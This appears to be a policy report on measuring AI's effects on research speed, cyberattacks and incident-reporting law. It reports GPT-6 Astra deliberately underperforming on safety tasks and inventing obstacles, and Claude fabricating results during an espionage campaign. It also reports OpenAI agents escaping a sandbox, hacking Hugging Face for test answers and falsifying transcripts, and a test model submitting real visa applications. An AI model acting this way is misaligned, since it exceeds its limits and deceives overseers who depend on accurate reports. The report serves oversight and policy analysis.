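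Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress if progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the threshold is sharp and the measurements are imprecise, the warning needs to be triggered before the central estimate reaches the threshold.

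### Whether both sets of results can be right

The CRUX experiments and METR's assessment are consistent with each other. An agent with excellent engineering skills and poor judgement cannot replace a research team, but it can save time for people who supply the judgement. METR also studied Anthropic's internal models up to October, while CRUX tested public models in the summer.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work that humans still do to limit how much AI speeds up research. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes about 1.98 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same amount, the project goes about nine times as fast.

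A doubling of progress therefore doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. It will level off near its present rate if AI has automated the half of the work that is easy to automate, but keep rising if AI is still taking over further parts of the job. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bottlenecks often become visible only once they start to block progress. The next few readings of Anthropic's index should help show which is happening, and so would shadow evaluations of the models its staff use.

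### A model that did worse work without saying so

All of these tests depend on the model trying to do well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did not try to. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

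The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If evaluators had seen only the 10%, they would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. A company could then wrongly conclude that its model was safely below a threshold for automated research. A low score on a dangerous capability is now weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago. But the finding does not show that every score is too low, since Astra did better under the other description and OpenAI's experiment covered only some kinds of work.

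Reading the logs may not solve the problem. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its symptoms resemble what Kirgis and colleagues found in their agents, which also gave up on promising approaches too early. The researchers attributed this to poor judgement. They are probably right, particularly about the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in which OpenAI found no gap. Kirgis and colleagues did find five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught each one before the final draft. The same logs would be harder to interpret with a model like Astra, because an agent that gives up deliberately can offer the same reasons as one that doesn't know what to try next.

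Evaluators can copy OpenAI's method and give a model the same task under several descriptions. A large difference between the scores would mean that at least one understates what the model can do. The method works less well if the model recognises every version as a test and holds back equally on all of them. According to Transformer, Astra mentions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did that it is being evaluated, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this weakened its own test results.

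## What attackers did with AI: the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026

Cyberattacks are the only kind of misuse for which capability tests, AI companies' reports on malicious users and records of actual harm cover the same period. In April 2026, an AI model took over a simulated company network for the first time in a British government test. In November, British officials reported that AI-assisted attacks on real organisations had risen markedly since September. The test therefore seems to have given about five months' warning, although the attackers appear to have relied largely on cheap open models and resold access to commercial ones, while the model that passed the test was available only to selected organisations.

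### Who can see an attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The model has to work its way through a network until it controls all of it. AISI knows which model it tested, what the model did and how often it succeeded, and it can repeat the test on each new model. Simulations can't show who would use the model or whom they would attack.

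AI companies can watch some real attackers. If somebody misuses Claude, Anthropic can read the person's instructions and ban the account. But it has only Claude's description of what happened on the victim's network, and it can't see attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Victims know best how much harm an attack did to them. They can report the attack to the police, a privacy regulator or an agency such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which handles serious incidents. Some never do, and the rest have only the traces the attacker left, which rarely show whether a person or a model chose each step.

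### The spying campaign that Claude largely ran

In September 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team found that hackers were using the company's AI model, Claude, to spy on other organisations. Anthropic published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and other fields. Claude did up to 90% of the intrusion work, according to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

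Anthropic could find the campaign because the attackers used its service. But Claude's account of the attacks was unreliable. It included made-up usernames and passwords, and it presented public information as secrets Claude had extracted, as the accountancy body ICAEW noted that month. An investigator who believed everything in the transcripts would have overestimated the damage.

The campaign took place about seven months before any model completed AISI's small test network. Real misuse could come first because the test required a complete takeover with no human help, whereas the spies could step in when Claude got stuck and might have needed only a few successes among 30 targets.

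Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, links one numbered group to the November 2025 report and 37 to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. These counts don't measure how fast misuse grew, because the first report described a single campaign and the second gathered many cases.

### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help them find and fix flaws in important software.

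AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview started inside the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

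The model could do more than this first result showed. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The organisations in Project Glasswing seem to have had this stronger version since April 7. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about a month before a second company had a model as good as the version AISI first tested.

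Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos’ cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) combined about 15 sets of tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. These tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already found.

The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing had paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup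 AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

### What officials saw in the autumn

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. On August 19, US agencies described an "active threat" from hackers using AI to write tools aimed at industrial controllers, the devices that run pumps and similar equipment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

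But in late September, nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, though experts had still not seen the number of flaws attackers exploited rise in line with the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

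Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported that the marked rise had begun in September. Organisations in several sectors had described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent run much of an attack. Security staff originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent.

Two explanations could reconcile the November statements. Victims and investigators may have taken weeks to recognise what had happened in September. Or AI-assisted attacks may have risen without much change in the total number of attacks, because criminals who would have attacked anyway switched to AI.

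Sixteen security companies told Reuters that the total number of breaches had risen by between 30% and 100% in a year, and some were turning victims away because they had no staff to help them. Not every company agreed that it was struggling to keep up (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police forces and other critical organisations around the world since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the bureau did not name the American agencies affected. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that the bureau did not say how many incidents there were, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

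### AISI's hardest network, beaten on first use

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company with sensitive commercial research. The network follows many good security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed attempt. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so.

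GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A set-up error also gave them more initial access than AISI intended, and again nobody was defending the network.

The absence of defenders matters because the newer models may be no better than older ones at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests in which Astra scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The NCSC expects attacks by such models to be detectable, though detection helps only organisations that respond in time.

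GPT-5.6 Sol never achieved a complete takeover and the next model did so in every attempt, so counting only complete takeovers would have given no early warning. Partial results, such as the number of steps completed on The Last Ones, give more notice, and a developer's own tests can too. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

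### Did the tests give five months' warning?

The length of the warning depends on which sign one counts from.

| Sign | Date | Months before September 2026 | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC forecast of more attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 | May 2025 | 16 | Yes |
| Anthropic finds the spying campaign | September 2025 | 12 | No, published in November |
| AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete is doubling every 4.7 months | February 2026 | 7 | No, published in May |
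| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | April 2026 | 5 | Yes |
| Five Eyes alert | June 2026 | 3 | Yes |
| Artex appears | July 2026 | 2 | Yes |

The end date is also uncertain. The FBI has traced malicious use of Artex back to at least August, and using that date would shorten every interval by a month.

AISI also tested a different ability, which was whether the strongest available model could take over a whole network from the inside. In the autumn, attackers mainly used agents to search organisations' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the tools gave attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If so, attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview, and the five-month interval may be partly a coincidence.

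The April result could still have predicted the September rise. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, so an open model might have matched Mythos Preview's April performance between August and October. AISI could check by testing the models that attackers used against The Last Ones. If those models fail, the ability that Mythos Preview showed in April did not cause the rise.

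The best prediction in the table came from the NCSC and did not depend on a frontier model. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the volume of attacks on systems that lacked security fixes. It was right about the kind of attack and roughly right about the date, although "by 2027" gave organisations little idea of when to act.

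### What defenders did with the time

Another reading is that governments and companies had enough warning but did too little. The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, which supports this reading. The weaknesses were familiar, and the owners of the affected systems could have fixed most of them before September.

By November, major software suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it, and no supplier's update can correct the hospital's own mistakes, such as a forgotten access key. Project Glasswing paid mainly to find unknown flaws in important software. The autumn's attackers did their damage through known flaws that organisations had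 left unfixed, a problem that most of the new money did not address.

Five months was also a short time to deal with decades of neglect, and installing fixes quickly can break things. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November outages in the US seem to have come partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, while the NCSC considers automated AI defences not yet mature enough to rely on.

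Nobody knows how much worse the autumn would have been without the spring's fixes. If attacks doubled when they would otherwise have tripled, the records would show only the doubling. It is fair to say that known precautions would have prevented most of the attacks, but the evidence cannot show how many more organisations could have taken them in five months.

### Cheap models and a free tool

The third reading is that the rise came from the spread of cheap tools, so governments should have watched that spread instead of the best models. The NCSC's explanation fits this reading well. It said attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at low cost by combining the new frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' models.

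CrowdStrike, a security company that follows dozens of groups that use AI agents, has seen the same pattern. Its analyst Eric Loui said that many of these groups rely on older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, including the open Chinese model DeepSeek. In one attack on a health organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only basic instructions, and the agent found a way in after 90 minutes.

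Making attacks cheaper can increase harm even if the attacks are no better. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, whether a person or an agent makes them. A criminal with $10,000 who spends $1,000 on each attempt can try ten targets and will succeed, on average, 0.1 times. If an agent cuts the cost to $50, the same money pays for 200 attempts and an average of two successes. An uplift study that compared success per attempt would find a ratio of 1, although the expected harm had risen twentyfold. This is how the NCSC could say both that the tools gave attackers no new capability and that they amounted to "an uplift in capability".

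Artex appeared in July as a free, open-source tool and was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet by November 24, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security staff, and careful attackers would hide theirs, so the count is a poor estimate of the number of criminals. But weekly counts could have shown in August or September that the tool was spreading quickly, well before victims' reports showed a trend.

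This reading has the best support of the three, but it goes too far if it dismisses tests of frontier models. The cheap models of 2026 can do what only the best models could do some time earlier. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* expected open models to reach the level shown on Zero Energy during 2027. Tests of the best models can therefore show what criminals will be able to do later, and data on diffusion show how soon. The NCSC did not publish how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers. The difference matters because companies can cut off resold access but cannot withdraw an open model.

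### Why it is hard to tell that an attack used AI

A victim's computers may show that the attacker worked very fast, tried everything and never took a break. An AI agent could leave these signs, but so could the ordinary automated tools that hackers have used for decades. The NCSC finds the current frameworks easy to detect because they are so noisy, and warns that later ones may be stealthier.

Investigators can also look for traces of a particular tool. The FBI has published 102 internet addresses and other identifying marks of Artex, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Looking for traces works only for tools that investigators already know. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools or to follow a family of malicious programs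 from one victim to the next.

Publishing such marks can create a false trend. Suppose 100 attacks a month involve AI, and investigators recognise ten of them in August. After they learn from an alert what to look for, they recognise 50. The recorded number has risen fivefold, although the attackers have changed nothing. This could explain some of the rise that the NCSC dates to September, because agencies and companies were looking much harder for AI by November.

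"Used AI" also covers very different things. The hackers in the August warning about industrial controllers had AI write their tools, while in the 2025 spying campaign Claude carried out most of the intrusions. A count that includes anyone who asked a chatbot to correct an email would soon include nearly every attack and stop being useful.

Proof that an attacker used AI does not show that the attack would have failed without it. The past record makes it hard to tell how much risk AI adds (its marginal risk). The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That 129% rise is larger than any in the Reuters survey, and it happened before Artex existed. Attacks can evidently more than double for other reasons, so a doubling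 in 2026 is not enough to show that AI was responsible.

People also have reasons to blame AI. A company that ignored a security fix for a year may prefer to say that it was hit by an AI attack, and a security firm may gain business from such attacks. A victim can also miss attackers' use of AI by never looking for signs of it. Some events turn out not to be attacks, and officials attributed most of the November outages in the US to technical faults.

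### What a funded programme would have to collect

A measurement programme could pay specialists to investigate a random sample of reported incidents, rather than every attack, thoroughly and with the same methods. If the share involving AI agents rose from 20% to 40%, comparing two samples of 100 incidents, one from before the rise and one from after, would detect the change nearly nine times in ten. The investigators should record how AI was used and how sure they are, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. They should also record the dates of the break-in and the report, how long a fix had been available, and what the attack cost the victim.

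Incident reports leave out failed attacks and attacks that victims don't disclose. Decoy computers, kept online only to attract attackers, could fill part of this gap. If a government ran several thousand of them and didn't change the decoys or the detection methods, better reporting could not explain a rise in attacks on them. Some decoys should have old, known weaknesses and others should be fully up to date, to show whether attackers were succeeding against better-protected systems.

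AI companies could supply evidence of what attackers did by reporting banned accounts in a common format, including when the misuse began, how they discovered it, what kind of target it involved and whether the access came through a reseller. A trusted agency could then match these cases to victims' reports, which is the only way to show how often attacks that look successful in a transcript really were. In the 2025 campaign, for example, it could have compared the successes reported in Claude's output with what the 30 organisations had lost.

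No company has the transcripts for open-weight models, so the programme would have to test the models directly. Every few months, AISI could run the open models that criminals favour, together with their frameworks, on its existing test networks, The Last Ones and Zero Energy. It would learn how far those models trail the best closed ones, and whether a new framework makes an old model more dangerous. A typical run by the Astra models costs a few hundred dollars or less, so the AI would cost very little compared with a major breach.

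The programme would also have to track how long hospitals, councils and small businesses take to install fixes. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

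## Laws and agreements that make companies disclose

Governments get most of the records that a measurement programme would need only if somebody volunteers them. Four laws force, or will soon force, developers of the most advanced models to disclose some information: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act. They cover serious accidents, safety plans and, in Illinois, audits, but require very little disclosure about how people use AI, how far it has spread or how much it helps attackers. It is also doubtful whether the American laws cover incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

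### What developers must report after an incident

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three state laws share a template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places extra duties on "large" developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds.

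All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A catastrophe counts if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property, and the model contributed in one of a few listed ways. Deception counts even if nobody is injured, provided the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

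The EU AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on how severe it is.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
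| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Same definition | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
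| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary by 2029 | No duty to publish reports |

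In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws, but officials may share them with other parts of government.

California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline can be further apart than they look, because the two periods start at different moments. Suppose a company has good reason to suspect an incident on March 1 and confirms it on March 11. Its New York report would be due by March 4. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 11 and report it on March 26.

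Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. A small developer that doesn't report an incident in California therefore breaks the law without risking the law's main penalty, a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

### What the clauses leave out

Under SB 53, a developer that releases a frontier model has to publish the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. The law does not require figures on how many people actually use the model, what they use it for or how much of their work it does. New York's separate disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. To measure ordinary use, governments still depend on the usage indices that companies publish voluntarily.

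The EU goes somewhat further. Casper and colleagues credited it with requiring reports on use and effects after deployment, and its AI Act does make providers of "high-risk" systems monitor how their products perform. But this monitoring is meant to check whether a product remains safe and lawful, so it would not show how many firms use AI or how deeply.

The state laws address uplift only indirectly. They require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results and the role of outside evaluators. A summary could include a wet-lab trial, but the developer decides whether to run one and could instead rely on a written test like the one Reflection AI used for Beam.

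One exclusion sets a useful baseline for marginal risk. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people could find it in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model, such as a website or a textbook. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model would have given the same answer.

The laws also would not have covered most of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the FBI reported that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. A single attack would also have to cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers do not have to report the malicious accounts they ban. Many of the cheap open models that attackers used may fall below the computing threshold.

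SB 53 comes closest to covering AI research inside companies. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this covers only assessments the developer chooses to conduct. A company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing these risks less carefully.

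### Proposals to make employers report job losses

None of the four laws measures AI's effect on employment. In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to prepare for disruption to the labour market. The order calls for data on AI's employment effects and possible changes to the law on advance notice of mass layoffs (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026, *California Governor issued Executive Order on AI workforce disruption*). The plan includes closer tracking of hiring and payrolls, according to the Governor of California (2026). The order is directed at state agencies, so employers have no new duty unless California changes its rules.

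US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would make large companies report AI-related job changes to the Department of Labor every quarter, but it does not appear to have become law.

Payroll data can show that a company has stopped hiring but not why. Employers could state the reason, but a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, while one that has automated jobs may fear the publicity. Layoff notices would also miss any jobs added because of AI. In the Census supplement, slightly more firms said AI had increased employment than said it had reduced it.

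### Which law covered the Hugging Face breach?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access.

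The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Nobody had told them to target the company. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 took part in the attack. According to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, by OpenAI, the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Only California's law and the EU Act applied in July, but the outcome would probably be the same under all three state laws because their definitions match. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories in those definitions require serious harm, which nobody had reported. That leaves the fourth, deception of the developer, which has three conditions.

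One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. LawAI later reported that some had falsified their own transcripts, which makes this condition much easier to meet. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it. It arguably did, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software, not whether they would attack a real company.

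The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach revealed worrying abilities, but it caused limited damage and no injuries. California officials said it did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The incident also might not qualify if the unreleased model used too little computing power to count as a frontier model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

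A report to California would have added little anyway. The state's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much the breach reflects the models' abilities and how much a badly secured test.

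OpenAI did notify the EU, but it is not clear that it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. Only one of the harms it lists, "serious harm to property", plausibly fits, and lawyers usually take this to mean physical property. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document is binding on a court.

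The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the more powerful one. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the breach on the Commission's reading, though probably not on a literal one.

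That uncertainty affects what regulators learn. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office. If the agents had all run on unreleased models, a company could more easily argue that the Act did not apply.

### How aviation and medicine collect reports

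American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and warns others about the hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. An independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates serious crashes and publishes its findings.

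Drug makers in the US have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected medical problem in someone who took their product, whether or not they believe the drug caused it. Regulators then look for patterns across the reports. This approach would suit AI, where causes are also uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended adverse event reporting for AI, but SB 53 makes developers decide whether an event demonstrates a higher risk before they have to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce the information needed for that judgement.

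LawAI proposes replacing the judgement with events that a developer can observe. Its main amendment would make a developer report any theft of unreleased model parameters, autonomous cyberattack or escape from its controls, even if nobody suffered harm. It would also cover:

- near misses and other events that the developer itself considers important for public safety
- incidents involving any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold
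- quarterly reports on risks, including those from automated AI research

The state would gain the power to demand records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and warn other developers whose systems have the same weakness. Companies would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could not avoid reporting them by failing to look.

Wider reporting could bring officials so many trivial reports that they miss a serious one, and engineers might spend the first hours of an emergency filling in forms. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over. LawAI also raises the idea of protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as in aviation. That would encourage honesty, but full protection could excuse a company that had been reckless. A company that repeatedly runs hacking tests in a weak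 sandbox is a worse candidate for leniency than a pilot who makes an honest mistake.

### Why a collection of news stories misleads

Without such a system, researchers often turn to the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. Suppose that a year's incidents consist of 100 faked videos of politicians and 900 frauds using AI-written emails. If journalists cover half of the videos and 1% of the frauds, the database will gain 50 videos and nine frauds. Videos will make up 85% of the new entries but only 10% of the incidents. Collecting more news stories will not correct this, because the extra stories will have the same bias.

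Records of accidents inside AI companies have a similar problem. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent accidents only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. The database is missing any incident that none of them noticed or chose to reveal.

The database is still useful for showing that a type of harm can happen, and official reports could make it more useful. If it lists 50 incidents of one type, a regulator has reports of 40, and ten appear on both lists, then news stories covered a quarter of the regulator's cases. If they covered the same share of all cases, the true total would be about 200. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate would probably be too low, because dramatic incidents are more likely to reach both lists, but it would be better than treating 50 as the total. Only officials could make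 the comparison, because the state laws give the public only anonymised summaries.

### Changes under way in California and Washington

The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents have led California to reconsider its rules. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations on widening the definition of reportable incidents and on requiring large developers to host independent verifiers in their laboratories. The recommendations arrived in November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout development, and more transparency about automated AI research.

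These are still proposals. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the governor plans an order to help agencies prepare for new rules before they become law. The published recommendations would produce more evidence about accidents and AI research, but they do not mention measuring how the public uses AI.

The US government is designing its own process for reporting AI incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a visa application form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.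 Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

A federal process could reduce the number of reports some states receive. All three state laws let developers follow a federal standard instead if the state accepts it as at least equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California's law has no such requirement, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports unless federal officials shared them.

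### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of the most detailed evidence may come from private agreements. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

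In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Evaluators with this kind of access can study subjects the laws barely cover, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. They can also ask follow-up questions, whereas a state official may have only a short written report. But redactions can keep much of the evidence from the public, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

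These agreements were also voluntary. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor may have no financial ties to the company beyond payment for the work, and that payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit is narrower than METR's work because it checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

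Delays are a particular problem for early warning. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a model and criminals can obtain an open model with the same ability four months later, a one-month delay in publication shortens defenders' time to prepare by a quarter. Letting evaluators alert a government agency in confidence before the public report is released would avoid much of that loss.

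## Whether measurement could give warning in time

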